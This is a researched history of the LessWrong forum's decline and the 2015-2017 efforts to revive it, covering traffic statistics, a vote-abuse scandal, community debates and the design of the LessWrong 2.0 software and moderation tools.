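# The attempts to revive LessWrong in 2015 to 2017 and the LessWrong 2.0 beta

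## What LessWrong was and how it declined

LessWrong is a website where people discuss human rationality, meaning how to form accurate beliefs and act on them, and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as its main writers. According to LessWrong's wiki, Yudkowsky had made less progress in AI safety research than he wanted, so he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required. He planned to return to research once a lasting community could train new researchers. In February 2009 he moved his essays to a new site, lesswrong.com, and Hanson kept the blog.

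Readers call those essays the Sequences. Regular users expected one another to have read them, which gave the site a shared vocabulary. The site ran on a copy of Reddit's software. Users voted posts and comments up or down, and the writer gained or lost points called karma. Polished essays went into a section called Main and everything else into Discussion, which had an Open Thread for remarks too minor for their own post. According to *Data Analysis of LW*, a 2019 post by an analyst on the site's later team, the median Main post was about 1,000 words long and the median Discussion post about 300.

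Two non-profits had close ties to the site. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe and gained donors and publicity through LessWrong. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which took that name in 2012, teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, and several of the site's early writers went to work there.

### How far the site fell, and when

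Google Analytics counted 52.2 million pageviews and 19.7 million sessions, or visits, between February 2009 and the first days of January 2017. riceissa (2017), in *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*, described a general decline from early 2012. riceissa is the user name of Issa Rice, and the daily figures behind the post, which Rice, in *LessWrong analytics post*, put online, add up to these yearly totals:

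| Year | Pageviews (millions) | Change on year before | Sessions (millions) | Pages per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (from 26 February) | 2.33 | | 0.83 | 2.8 |
| 2010 | 5.26 | | 1.77 | 3.0 |
| 2011 | 8.36 | +59% | 2.51 | 3.3 |
| 2012 | 10.10 | +21% | 3.54 | 2.9 |
| 2013 | 8.59 | −15% | 3.23 | 2.7 |
| 2014 | 7.24 | −16% | 2.94 | 2.5 |
| 2015 | 6.23 | −14% | 2.76 | 2.3 |
| 2016 | 4.10 | −34% | 2.13 | 1.9 |

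LessWrong's monthly pageviews peaked at 971,248 in April 2012. By October 2016 they were down to 295,445, about 30% of the peak. Between 2012 and 2016, pageviews fell 59% and visits fell 40%. Pageviews fell more because people opened fewer pages per visit. The number of pages per visit had been dropping since 2011, when total traffic was still growing fast.

Pageviews are only a rough guide to a community's health, though. The most viewed post, "Don't Get Offended", had 681,000 views but a net score of only 32 votes, and one commenter pointed out that it ranked high on Google for its own title. "How to Be Happy" was second with 551,000 views, and 89% of the visits that began at its main address also ended there. A lot of the traffic came from strangers using a search engine. The totals are also inexact, because Google estimates them from samples when a site is large. Traffic had also fallen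 from a high level. Vipul Naik, who obtained the data, noted that LessWrong still drew five to ten times the traffic of the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site for people who try to do good using evidence and calculation.

Other people date the fall to 2015. The later team's short history of LessWrong places it in 2015 and 2016, and the analyst behind *Data Analysis of LW* called the years 2015 to 2017 "The Great Decline". The analyst was counting something else: how many logged-in users posted, commented, voted and read each month. Most of those measures peaked around 2011 and then held steady or slipped slowly until 2015, when they dropped. So the regulars kept writing, at a gently falling rate, for about three years after the wider audience began to shrink. (The analyst professed only half to trust the work, and left out posts with two or fewer upvotes. Discussion posts had in fact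 been thinning out since 2011.)

The two datings of the decline conflict less than they seem to, because traffic also fell slowly at first and then steeply, from 712,735 pageviews in March 2015 to 411,354 that December. By then the core of active users was very small. *LessWrong 2.0* (Vaniver, 2015), posted that month, quoted a user who had found only seven people with more than 100 karma from the past 30 days; 58 points were enough for a place among the top fifteen contributors. Vaniver is the user name of Matthew Graves, a moderator, and his post shares only its title with the site that opened in 2017. The analyst found no new users commenting in the last stretch before that site opened.

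Any explanation of the decline therefore has to account for both why growth stopped in 2011 and 2012 and why the slow decline became steep in 2015.

### Testing the explanations against the dates

The timing of the best-known writers' departure fits the end of growth well. According to the wiki, many core members left around 2013, some for the growing circle of friends and projects in the San Francisco Bay Area and some for blogs where they could write without asking whether a subject was acceptable. By then MIRI had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to concentrate on research, and CFAR did most of its teaching offline. These moves began before 2013. According to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, CFAR's new name became public in May 2012, a month after the traffic peak.

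Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain and was probably its most popular author after Yudkowsky, opened his own blog, Slate Star Codex, on 13 February 2013. LessWrong's traffic had already been falling for ten months, so his leaving cannot have started the decline, though it surely deepened it. In the community's 2016 survey, 832 respondents were active on Slate Star Codex and 353 on LessWrong. Vaniver thought a personal blog had an advantage no group site could match, because journalists and other outsiders could link to Alexander without seeming to endorse everything else on LessWrong.

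None of this explains why traffic fell in 2015, but the fall followed the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long serial that Yudkowsky had been publishing on a fan-fiction site since February 2010. Its author's notes linked to LessWrong, and more than a quarter of respondents to the 2016 survey had found LessWrong through the story. The last chapter came out on 14 March 2015. Pageviews that month were 18% above the monthly average for 2014, and by December they had fallen 42%. The timing doesn't show that the story's end caused the fall, but it could plausibly have cut off a supply of new readers when the site no longer had the writers to attract others.

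The move to social media was gradual. The 2016 survey found almost as many people active in the rationalist part of Tumblr (350) as on LessWrong itself. The 2019 analyst suspected that people had once used the old site for some of the things they later did on Facebook. That would explain a loss of casual comments and short posts, but not why strangers stopped arriving from Google.

Vaniver, who also argued that the site had served its purpose, thought that by 2012 people had said most of what they then could about rationality, and that nobody knew what should come next. The date is right, but Alexander and others still had things to write about, and they went on writing for large audiences about medicine, politics and much else. Material that plainly belonged on LessWrong had run short, and the site's rules were unclear. People couldn't be sure whether effective altruism was on topic, or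 whether a given essay belonged in Main, in Discussion or in the Open Thread. Vaniver thought such doubts led people to write less, which brought fewer visitors, which led to even less writing. One user who replied to him kept an old list of half-baked post ideas and could no longer tell which were about rationality and which were just things to talk over with rationalists. The user found it easier to raise them at a party or with roommates at home.

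The rules are a weak explanation for the downturn in 2011 and 2012, because Main and Discussion already existed side by side when the site was at its busiest. Their more important effect was to make every other loss harder to repair.

One explanation for the decline is mass downvoting by a user called Eugine Nier. In 2014 staff of Trike Apps, the company that ran the software, looked into a complaint and found that Nier had downvoted more than half of everything one user had ever written, hundreds of comments in all. Kaj Sotala, a volunteer moderator, had them check other complaints and identified eight targets. Sotala (2014) explained in the comments on *Moderator action*, the post that announced Nier's permanent ban on 3 July, that Nier had given one target 26 times as many downvotes as the next most frequent downvoter had. Nier admitted that he had been weeding out people he thought insufficiently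 rational.

Nier came back under other names. Moderators banned one of the accounts, VoiceOfRa, in December 2015, and more followed. Downvoting required karma but upvoting did not, so he could use a handful of these extra accounts, or sockpuppets, to upvote his own comments and earn the karma for more downvotes. In the 2016 thread *Do you want to be like Kuro5hin*, whose title refers to an older discussion site, the user Viliam argued that the problem was an "army of sockpuppet accounts" and not downvoting itself, because Nier would just change his methods if downvotes were removed.

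Some targets of the vote abuse described its effect on them in the comments on Sotala's announcement. One had come to the site less, read less and "especially" posted less. Another, a prolific writer, had moved to Facebook and did not expect to return, though she also gave other reasons, including the friendlier tone there. Nier was not the only one doing this. Another voter had a balance of 1,625 downvotes against a single user. Complaints of this kind go back to January 2012, so vote abuse could have been a cause of the early decline, but the scale of that decline makes this unlikely, because most readers never logged in and had no karma to lose. Vote abuse looks more serious for the later years, because eight discouraged regulars is a lot for a site with seven really active contributors.

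### Alexander's eight points and Habryka's reply

The fullest account of the decline by someone who lived through it is Alexander (2017), *Comment on 'A history of the rationality community?'*, posted on Reddit on 15 August 2017. Alexander gave eight reasons, beginning with Yudkowsky's talents. He wrote that Yudkowsky had odd and varied interests but could make decision theory, metaphysics and self-help feel like parts of one philosophy. When other people wrote about the same things, the site read like a random bulletin board. Yudkowsky could also avoid being either boring or a crackpot, while most writers ended up as one or the other, so somebody always had a complaint. Yudkowsky's subjects, from AI to the failings of academia, also attract cranks, so many that it became embarrassing to be seen on the site.

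Two more of the reasons concern the community. It had begun to parody itself, with posts that strung its jargon together in ways that made other users wince. It was also an awkward mixture of Google engineers who had physics doctorates and clever, lonely teenagers who had decided this was their tribe, and little appealed to both groups.

Alexander also blamed unclear rules. LessWrong had a norm against politics, but nobody had spelled it out or enforced it well, so new converts to the left and right came to promote their views, and Nier could punish those who disagreed with him. The distinction between Main and Discussion was also vague. Few people felt confident enough to post in Main, and some of those who did were too new to know better, yet the site displayed their work to everyone. Alexander's last reason was reputation. Established writers came to see LessWrong as a bad place to post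 and left it to newcomers, which confirmed that opinion.

He warned that the projects to revive the site were doomed because they were trying to break "coincidental vicious cycles", meaning the bad reputation and the empty Main section, while ignoring the rest of his list.

Alexander wrote from memory, as one of the people who had left, and gave no dates, but his account fits the site's timeline fairly well. If the site depended on one man's ability to hold its subjects together, it should have stopped growing when he turned to other work, and it did. A reputation that reinforces itself can also build slowly for years and then quickly.

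Oliver Habryka, who by then was building the new site, replied in September 2017. He conceded that much of his effort had gone into politics, moderation and the two sections, but said he had spent about as much time on the reasons Alexander thought neglected. He considered the embarrassing posts normal. Undergraduates asked where computer science is heading will usually give naive answers, he wrote, and one had told him about a web app that would end political corruption for good. He argued that a community that takes in new members and encourages them to have opinions will always produce writing like this, and that newcomers learn when someone explains what is wrong with it. His interviews with top commenters suggested that people needed three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often, and six to eight to start posting often.

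Habryka therefore concluded that people should still write the bad essays, but that nobody should have to sort through them. He reduced Alexander's first five reasons to two failures: the site had not separated good writing from bad, and it had not enforced its norms against people who could not take part productively. Better scoring and a front page of selected posts could fix the first. As for Yudkowsky's talent, Habryka named half a dozen other people, including Alexander, who could write sensibly on the same subjects.

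The two men differed on this point. If Yudkowsky's talent was what held LessWrong together, no filter could revive it, because a filter only sorts what people submit. Habryka was betting that enough good writing already existed on other sites, and that the people producing it would return if the site improved. The size of Alexander's own readership is evidence that the writing existed, but it is little evidence about whether those writers would return, since they had left for reasons that a better front page would not obviously remove.

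Habryka also thought people should ask why LessWrong would have succeeded, rather than why it had declined. He argued that problems accumulate on any online platform, and that a platform should be expected to decay if nobody has the motivation, mandate and resources to fix them. That can't explain the timing by itself, but it does explain why known faults lasted so long, and the Nier affair supports his argument. Sotala had never volunteered to moderate; someone simply told him that he was a moderator. When he banned Nier, he found that the ban stopped a user from posting but not from voting. Almost two and a half years later, on 1 December 2016, Vaniver switched off downvoting for the whole site because administrators still had no easy way to see who was voting on comments (Vaniver, 2016, *Downvotes temporarily disabled*).

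Habryka also criticized himself for putting off work on LessWrong for months. He had vaguely believed that Arbital, another web project, would solve the site's problems, though Arbital's team had never really promised that.

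## Two attempts to save the old site, December 2015 to January 2017

### Repair or closure

Vaniver published the post *LessWrong 2.0* in the first half of December 2015, and other posts were linking to it by the 14th. He had already found a programmer, and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, and Matt Fallshaw, who ran Trike Apps, were willing to change the software and pay for the work. He had also talked to many of the well-known writers who had left. None had much reason to return alone, so he suggested they all come back at once. Everyone who answered was sorry the site had declined and interested in a joint return, and many had something they could write for it.

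Vaniver still doubted that LessWrong was worth reviving. He compared it to a booster rocket that drops away after lifting its payload, in this case MIRI, which now had the funding and publicity it wanted. Readers outgrew the site too, he thought, because improving themselves eventually took more than reading about it. He thought other causes had also gained from people who picked up LessWrong's way of thinking, but that people working on those causes wrote little for the site because it was so closely associated with Yudkowsky and MIRI.

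Vaniver saw three jobs that LessWrong could do, but thought something else might do each of them better. It could direct the community's attention to new essays, events and fundraisers, but most of the writing now appeared elsewhere, so a page of links on Reddit or a magazine with an editor would do. It could welcome and teach newcomers, but he thought a wiki suited that better than separate essays by different authors. It could also help people find meetups, but Vaniver lived in Austin, Texas, and the site's map listed a meetup in Brussels among the five closest to him. His local group used an email list because many of its members rarely looked at LessWrong.

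He concluded that the community should either make the site good at all three jobs or close it to new posts and comments and keep it as an archive. It could close at the end of December or on 5 March, the anniversary of its opening, as long as there were replacements to send people to. He leaned "heavily" towards the archive because old links kept bringing in newcomers, who would take the few remaining users for typical rationalists. He thought an honest closure would be better.

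Some readers disagreed. One, who had been to several meetups in Paris, liked having the essays, discussions and meetups in one place and probably wouldn't bother with a separate replacement for each. Another, who had commented on the site for about three years, doubted that any redesign would help unless a strong leader who also wrote well came forward.

### The repairs of 2016

The reaction to the post changed Vaniver's mind. In *Upcoming LW Changes*, Vaniver (2016) announced on 3 February that he would try to renovate the site, and that Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallshaw had given him editor powers. He planned for volunteers to do much of the programming in return for karma, and invited anyone who wanted to be paid for a solid block of work to get in touch. Nick Tarleton, a would-be volunteer, had complained that nobody could tell whether a change would be accepted, or even who decided. Vaniver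 answered that he now decided, because the other three were too busy. A Trike programmer still chose when changes went live.

Vaniver's most visible change was to close Main to new posts and send everything to Discussion, so writers no longer had to choose between the two. In the comments on *Less Wrong Potential Changes* (2016), a collection of reform proposals, he explained that he did not think anyone yet knew enough about how people would use the site to divide it up in advance. At first, one user still managed to publish in Main, apparently through an exception meant for people editing their old posts.

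Vaniver also wanted LessWrong to accept link posts, which send the reader to an essay on another site and collect the discussion on LessWrong. He hoped these would bring the scattered writers back while letting them keep control of their own blogs. By November people were using them heavily, and 22 of the 50 highest-scoring posts that LessWrong's archive lists for that month are links to other sites.

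A user called Elo read more than 1,000 comments and spent over 65 hours compiling proposals for the site. The 11-page document covered a new home page, new sections, tags, a new karma system and a welcome for newcomers. A volunteer who was redesigning the home page showed the existing one to a spouse and some friends, the kind of thoughtful people the site wanted, and all of them found it confusing or intimidating. Elo proposed measuring success partly by the number of comments and words per month. Viliam objected that this rewarded quantity, and said he would prefer a smaller amount of good writing.

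None of this stopped the decline. Monthly pageviews fell another 28% between December 2015 and October 2016.

### Salamon's case for a single conversation

Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, made the second attempt on 27 November 2016. Where Vaniver had spent the year on the site's machinery, she addressed the people who had left it. Salamon (2016), in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, argued as follows:

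1. The world is in great danger, and needs exceptionally good thinking to survive.
2. The rationalist and effective altruist communities have a real chance of helping, and their record so far is some evidence for this.
3. To help, they must think together in a way that accumulates. The subjects include AI safety, the wider state of the world, and methods of thinking.
4. People do this better in a single conversation, where they answer one another, share terms, build on arguments they have already accepted, and either fix or defend the errors that others find.
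5. Such a conversation works much better when everyone can assume that everyone else has read the same posts.
6. LessWrong used to provide this, and no other place does so now.

Salamon saw that most of the benefit of writing for a shared site goes to people other than the writer, so she asked writers to treat posting there as a kind of civic duty. She named several who planned to post more, including Sarah Constantin and Ben Hoffman.

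The first two steps explain Salamon's urgency, but her case for LessWrong depends on the fourth and fifth. One commenter had "serious doubts" that the community was so much wiser than everyone else that its members should mainly read one another, and suspected ordinary in-group bias. Another replied that economists also mostly cite one another, and that their field has survived. The comparison supports Salamon on the value of a specialist conversation but weakens her fifth step, since economists build on each other's work without all reading one website.

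Elo challenged the same step by pointing out that "Crony Beliefs", an essay on a personal blog, had recently spread through the community without help from any central site. Salamon replied that spreading was not enough, because a critic also has to know that other people have read the essay and trust that they will press its author to answer a sound objection. In other words, the community had lost common knowledge, in the sense that everyone knows what everyone else knows. This is a better argument than the one about reading, although a shared page of links with a good comment section might meet the need as well as a shared blog. Salamon's title allowed for "another" place, and she was ready to form a new one.

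Constantin's companion post, "A Return to Discussion", had gone up about three hours before Salamon's. She had noticed people moving from blogs and forums to short, fleeting posts on social media. She suspected that they were avoiding accountability, because a blog keeps everything its author has written in searchable form, where any stranger can find the mistakes. Fear of trolls could not fully explain the move, she argued, since a single tweet can attract a storm of them. She admitted that she was relying on impressions rather than measurements. Her remedy resembled Salamon's. She argued that open discussion is a common good, so people with a little online fame should resist the temptation to talk only to their friends. She promised to copy all her blog posts to LessWrong from then on.

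### Objections from writers, and the question of ownership

Salamon's thread grew to 365 comments, several about what a blogger would lose by coming back. One person who wrote for several communities explained that when the same essay appears on two sites, Google tends to favour the better-known one and may treat the author's own copy as spam. The commenter added that readers have no reason to follow a small blog if they can expect every good essay to appear on LessWrong. This person preferred links to the blog, which raise its standing with Google and bring it readers.

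Jacob Falkovich, whose blog Putanumonit mixed rationality with basketball statistics and Pokémon, worried instead that LessWrong would become less consistent as it took in more of the scattered writers. He had liked the old site's consistently high standard and thought much of his own writing was too light for it. He could accept almost any balance between consistency and including more writers if the site stated its standards clearly enough for writers to judge whether they met them.

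A user called Alexandros made the broadest criticism. He listed five "gremlins": Yudkowsky's lingering authority, the rule against politics, the demand that people publish on the site itself, the code, and a brand he compared to Myspace. He thought LessWrong should have collected links from its first day, and that it had lost Robin Hanson at once by insisting on original posts. He wanted to archive the old site, much as Vaniver had wanted to a year earlier, and replace it with something like Hacker News, where programmers share and discuss links. Some commenters accepted the idea of links but opposed allowing politics. One called the comments on Slate Star Codex a case study in why LessWrong should avoid the subject.

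Alexandros's point about ownership was the least disputed. Yudkowsky had left without formally handing the site to anyone, and Alexandros could not work out who owned it, who moderated it or who was working on it. He saw three organizations' logos at the top of the page and wondered whether those organizations owned the site. Vaniver had announced his powers as editor nearly ten months earlier, so even an interested user either had not learned of them or did not think they were significant.

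Alexandros said the site needed a "BDFL", or "benevolent dictator for life", the open-source term for one person with the final say over a project. Salamon nominated Vaniver. She wrote that Vaniver already had the technical powers of an administrator, but she suspected he was deferring to people who spent little time on the site. She wanted him to be able to set its norms, decide on changes and raise money. At least half a dozen people agreed. One asked whether they were choosing him only because he was well known, and others wanted to hear from more candidates. Vaniver said he had not accepted yet, partly to give people time to think of other candidates.

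A vote in a comment thread could not give him the site. When someone asked who could, Salamon said she could find the people at MIRI and Trike who had that power and start the conversation. They discussed transferring the domain name as proof that the authority was real.

### Why the repairs stalled

The volunteers Vaniver was counting on kept giving up. Viliam, a programmer, described the trouble in the comments on *Downvotes temporarily disabled*. The site used so many technologies that getting a copy to run on one's own computer was a large job. Adding a feature usually meant understanding every layer of the program, from web addresses down to the database. Viliam had spent several hours that weekend looking for the simplest existing feature he could copy, one that stores a single number for a user, and still could not see how its parts connected. Some functions took five to seven unexplained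 inputs with names one to three letters long.

The database was also odd. It had only two tables, which stored almost everything as pairs of names and values, so a query that would normally take one line of code took much more work. One volunteer who discovered this responded with a scream in capital letters and an appeal to Yog-Sothoth, but still promised to do the work.

Another volunteer, fluent in Python, spent four to six hours on the code and gave up after estimating that a first trivial change would take 10 to 15 more. The change would have let administrators see who had voted on a comment, which the moderators could not do. A ready-made virtual machine, meant to spare people the setup, had been running in early 2016, but this volunteer could not get it to work. Commenters in Salamon's thread estimated that proper repairs would cost $100,000 or more.

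Moderators could do little more than delete comments and ban users. They could not reverse a banned account's downvotes or find the extra accounts that voted but never wrote anything. A former moderator would have liked an anonymized offline copy of the voting records to search for abuse, but Trike's staff cited privacy when moderators asked for more direct access to the database. He had little leverage over Trike's programmers because the company was donating their time. He also blamed himself for never asking Yudkowsky who had the final say.

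Months earlier, in the comments on *Less Wrong Potential Changes*, Viliam had warned that he could create a new account and bring anybody's karma down to zero within a day, by hand. A user needed only 10 karma to vote, and he wanted a much higher limit for downvotes. Lumifer thought a higher limit would barely hinder a capable attacker. Vaniver worried that it would keep people with good taste who seldom wrote from downvoting. He preferred to give administrators two tools: a list of voters that appeared when they pointed at a comment's score, and a setting that reduced the weight of a suspect account's votes. By December, the list of voters was still missing for comments.

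Vaniver turned off all downvotes on 1 December, four days after Salamon's post, to stop Nier's abuse. Several users asked why he did not simply raise the karma needed to downvote to 100. He replied that nobody knew which accounts were Nier's, and that even at 1,000 Nier might have twenty accounts left. A still higher limit might leave about 50 people able to downvote and 5,000 able to upvote. The user steven0461 thought even that would be useful, because a plainly bad comment could then end up at −2 rather than +1. Vaniver called the shutdown a stopgap, but it was still in force seven weeks later, so the returning writers found a site where readers could not quickly push bad comments down.

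### The result after seven weeks

The writers returned for a while. A few, including Constantin, Hoffman, Scott Alexander and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, had posted earlier in November, before Salamon asked. Raymond Arnold, later a developer of the new site, reviewed the effort on 19 January under the user name Raemon. *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1* (Raemon, 2017) describes a week or two of heavy activity by old-timers after Salamon's request, followed by a decent number of good posts that were less inspiring than the first ones.

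The daily traffic figures that Rice put online fit his account:

| Period (2016) | Visits per day | Pageviews per day |
|---|---|---|
| 13–26 November, before Salamon's post | 5,654 | 10,575 |
| 27 November–10 December | 6,831 | 13,371 |
| 14–20 December | 6,067 | 11,556 |

Pageviews rose 26% in the first two weeks, but by the week before Christmas they were only 9% above their starting level. The starting period includes Thanksgiving, so the true rise was probably a little smaller. December's total was 17% above November's, but much of that increase came from 11, 12 and 22 December. On the 11th the site had 16,950 visits of about one and a half pages each, which looks more like outsiders following a link than community members returning to talk. Even with those days, December's 385,601 pageviews were 6% below December 2015.

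Raemon found the comments discouraging. He noted that on Facebook, the person who starts a discussion can delete an annoying comment immediately. He wondered whether LessWrong should hold the important essays and leave casual discussion to other places. He disliked link posts because they took him away from the site, though he couldn't say why that bothered him. Some commenters wanted a sentence or two explaining why they should follow a link, but the software did not allow this. Main had only partly gone away. About 10,000 people still subscribed to its feed, he recalled, but no one had explained how a post could be promoted to it.

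Others blamed the missing downvotes. Qiaochu Yuan wanted to see a lot of the material on the site "downvoted into oblivion", and Vaniver allowed that one could argue the revival had lost momentum when the best answer to vote abuse was to disable downvotes. Raemon reasonably replied that the site had not been particularly good a month earlier, when downvotes still worked. But steven0461 added that downvotes take time to have an effect, because they shape what people expect and who decides to stay. Seven weeks of data is too little to settle the question. Gordon Worley, a blogger who posted links on LessWrong, instead blamed the site's lack of respectability. He did not feel able to share its articles with outsiders, and said a writer who wanted a wider audience would publish elsewhere.

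The old code is a better explanation for the slow repairs than for the writers leaving again. In the community's 2016 survey, respondents who said what would bring them back had mostly asked for good content, and one commenter on Salamon's post predicted that activity would pick up only if the well-known writers returned. They returned for two weeks, while the site still ran on the old software, and activity did pick up, but the site had no way to keep them.

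Vaniver wrote in Raemon's thread that LessWrong had never been any organization's main concern, so he and others were setting up a new organization with the site as its main project. They had also decided, a few weeks before, that moving to a new codebase would be easier than repairing the old one. His "optimistic" estimate was two weeks until they were ready to move the database and perhaps another week for the move, but he did not know how much to multiply that by to get a realistic figure. Lumifer warned that LessWrong was not healthy enough to survive a switch to something unfinished. Vaniver agreed that switching too early would make the site worse, but worried that it might be too late if they waited for every feature. The new site opened to the public eight months later.

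## Building the new site: people, software and rules

Vaniver's estimate of about three weeks was far too short. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*, Vaniver (2017) admitted that he lacked some of the core skills and never had time to make the project his top priority. Oliver Habryka had joined him earlier that year and, by Vaniver's account, did the "lion's share" of the work from then on.

### The team, the money and the wait for Arbital

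From about May 2017, Habryka spent most of his time writing code and also interviewed dozens of users. Ben Pace ran the project with him, and both worked on it full-time. Raemon did part-time web development, and Vaniver gave part-time support and oversight from MIRI. Eric Rogstad helped Habryka set up the architecture and infrastructure, and Harmanas Chopra helped with the karma system and the interviews.

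The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, gave the project $80,000, and Rogstad gave $10,000. The money paid for salaries and running costs. The total was a little less than commenters had guessed repairing the old site would cost.

Legally, the site was a project of CFAR, not of the separate organization Vaniver had planned. CFAR helped with the accounting and let donors claim tax relief. In the comments on *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1*, Viliam had wanted some distance from CFAR, because CFAR had its own priorities and might neglect LessWrong. The site had its own staff and funding, which at least partly met his concern.

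Habryka spent months expecting Arbital to replace LessWrong, and could otherwise have started building the new site sooner. Yudkowsky had proposed Arbital in 2014, and a programmer began building it with him in January 2015, at first as a site for explaining difficult subjects. Few people would write such explanations, though many wanted to read them, so the company turned to online discussion. After Salamon's post, Arbital's team published a plan that overlapped heavily with what LessWrong needed. The team had three full-time programmers and a working site. They wanted readers to vote on explicit claims, and they wanted the best writing to reach more people. They wrote that replacing LessWrong was "not an explicit goal", but that they would probably import its archives if the community decided to move.

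A plan like that gave other people a reason to wait. Alexandros had warned about this in Salamon's thread, where he called hints that Arbital was "working on something" a really bad idea. He wrote that he would use vague promises if he wanted nothing to change for a few more years.

Early in 2017 Arbital's team split over what to do next, and Rogstad left. LessWrong gained a helper and a donor as a result, and it also took ideas from Arbital. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, the 2017 announcement of the closed beta, credited Arbital's original vision as an inspiration, especially for Habryka. The team planned to copy Arbital's prediction polls, in which readers estimate how likely a claim is to be true.

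### How the software handles a comment

Vaniver had picked the framework Telescope, later renamed Vulcan, because it could display comments in threads, with each reply under the comment it answers. He contrasted it with Discourse, another forum program. Telescope also organized its data much as Reddit did, so posts, link posts and comments each had an obvious place. The old site stored posts as HTML, the code of web pages, but Vaniver wanted people to write in Markdown, a simpler notation, so the team would have to convert the old posts or keep two editors.

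*Lesswrong2*, the project's guide for programmers, lists Vulcan, React, GraphQL and a text editor called Draft as the main parts. The closed-beta announcement adds Meteor and names a different editor, Slate. A comment passes through them like this:

1. A reader clicks to reply, and React draws the comment box. React is a Facebook library for building pages out of components, such as a comment or a vote button. A programmer describes how a component should look for any given data, and React redraws it when the data change.
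2. The reader submits the comment. The browser sends the server a request written in GraphQL, a language for reading and changing data. The request holds the text and identifies the post and the parent comment.
3. Meteor, the platform underneath Vulcan, runs the site's code on the server. Vulcan supplies what most forums need, including logins, data loading and search. It checks that the user has permission to comment, then saves the comment as a record in a database called Mongo.
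4. Someone else opens the page. That person's browser sends a GraphQL query for the fields it needs, such as the author, text and score. The server fetches them from Mongo, and React draws the comment in its place in the thread.

A programmer could follow this whole route in one language, since about 95% of the code was JavaScript. Each type of record had a file listing its fields, so its structure was easier to see than in the old database. Vulcan also kept features in separate packages. If the voting package was switched off, for example, the page would still load, but without vote buttons. A volunteer could work on one feature without first understanding all the others. The guide suggests small first jobs, such as adding keyboard shortcuts for bold and italic text or a count of unread messages.

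Habryka said he could now build link posts in an afternoon instead of three weeks. The comparison slightly overstates how much the software helped, because the three weeks included getting permission from several parties and hiring a contractor, who then had to learn the old code. Much of the time saved came from having one team in charge. The new framework could also be awkward. The guide's writer said he had not managed to get Vulcan's automatic profile pictures working, and that his attempt had broken the existing pictures.

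### The closed beta

In June 2017 the team started an invite-only beta at lesserwrong.com, with the old site's posts and comments up to May already imported. Habryka put a lot of work into keeping old links alive, and Vaniver said that any plan that broke them would have been rejected instantly. Before importing private messages, the team wanted volunteers to attack the system and try to read other people's messages.

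The team told testers that they did not think online discussion was "primarily a technical problem", and asked for help finding cultural faults as well as bugs. They promised to give the testers' comments and votes significant weight when deciding what to build next. In *LessWrong 2.0 feature roadmap and feature suggestions* (2017), updated on 27 August, Habryka planned to post a separate comment for each feature so that users could help rank the features.

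Some testers criticized the typography. One found that the font sizes varied too much for zooming the page to help. Another thought the text was too grey and the lines too far apart, and Habryka reworked the whole site's typography after talking to him.

### Three bottlenecks

About a week before the site opened to the public, Habryka published the reasoning behind its design. With a team now in charge, he saw three remaining bottlenecks: people could not build on earlier work, readers could not easily find the best posts, and moderators lacked usable tools. Some of his remedies already existed, and others were still ideas:

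| Feature | State in mid-September 2017 |
|---|---|
| Core writing featured on the front page | Working |
| Record of what each user has read | Working |
| User-made sequences | Built, though testers at first could not use the editor |
| Automatic import from other blogs | Working |
| Votes weighted by karma | Working |
| Tools for inspecting and cancelling votes | Under construction, due for the open beta |
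| Personal pages, promotion and a ranked front page | Planned |
| Sunshine Regiment of trusted users | In preparation |
| Meetup map and section for short posts | Planned, details undecided |
| Eigenkarma | Experimental |

Habryka thought the biggest problem was that the community couldn't build on earlier work. A Facebook discussion has no title and is hard to link to, so he could read an excellent one and forget it within a week. He compared the community to a field of physics with no journals and only one textbook, which was about ten years old.

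The new front page featured three works: *Rationality: A–Z*, the book version of the Sequences; *The Codex*, a selection of Alexander's essays; and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Habryka wanted it to be possible for a good enough post to join this canon and for strong enough criticism to change it.

Users could arrange posts, including other people's, into sequences that readers could vote on, and the site would feature the best. This gave people who were better at editing than writing a useful way to contribute. The site also tracked how much of a sequence each person had read, including what they had read on the old site, and offered a badge to those who finished. The badge addressed Salamon's wish that people could assume others had read the same posts. It could not show that they had understood the posts, and one commenter suggested adding quizzes.

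Most of the top contributors interviewed had spent at least three months just reading the Sequences and similar material, along with the comments, before they took part. The team therefore wanted to keep the discussion next to the essays, which the book version had not done. But interviews with successful contributors can't show how many other people gave up during those three months.

To help readers find the best posts, Habryka planned to publish each new post only on its author's page, much like a personal blog, and to show it to the author's subscribers. An author with enough karma, or a moderator with the author's permission, could then promote it to the front page. The front page would rank posts by karma and age, using a method from Hacker News, so a new post could appear above an older one with a higher score. Moderators would also pick about three posts a week for readers who wanted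 only the most important writing.

Writers would no longer have to judge whether an essay was good enough for Main. They could post it somewhere less prominent and let others decide whether to promote it, and many more people than before would be able to promote posts. Habryka also meant this system to keep beginners' naive essays out of most readers' way. The plan depended on experienced users looking through posts that nobody had promoted yet. If they read only the front page, a newcomer with no subscribers would have almost no readers.

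For established bloggers, the team had built a tool that watched a blog's feed and posted each new entry to LessWrong, either as a link or in full, as the author chose. Writers had to do very little, which was sensible given Arbital's experience. Its founder later concluded that people would keep doing what they already did, such as blogging, but would do hardly any extra work to improve debate. Posting the full text could still cause the problem with Google that a blogger had described in Salamon's thread. The team also wanted to let trusted authors moderate the comments on their own posts, a power that Raemon had valued on Facebook.

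The third bottleneck was moderation. The old site had relied on a few moderators with crude tools, and the team thought this had led to burnout and backlash. Habryka and Raemon were building tools to show who had upvoted a post and which IP address an account used, and to set all of a user's past and future votes to zero. Zeroing votes would have fixed the problem Sotala found in 2014, when a banned user could still vote. A shared IP address can suggest that several accounts belong to one person, though a determined user can change addresses.

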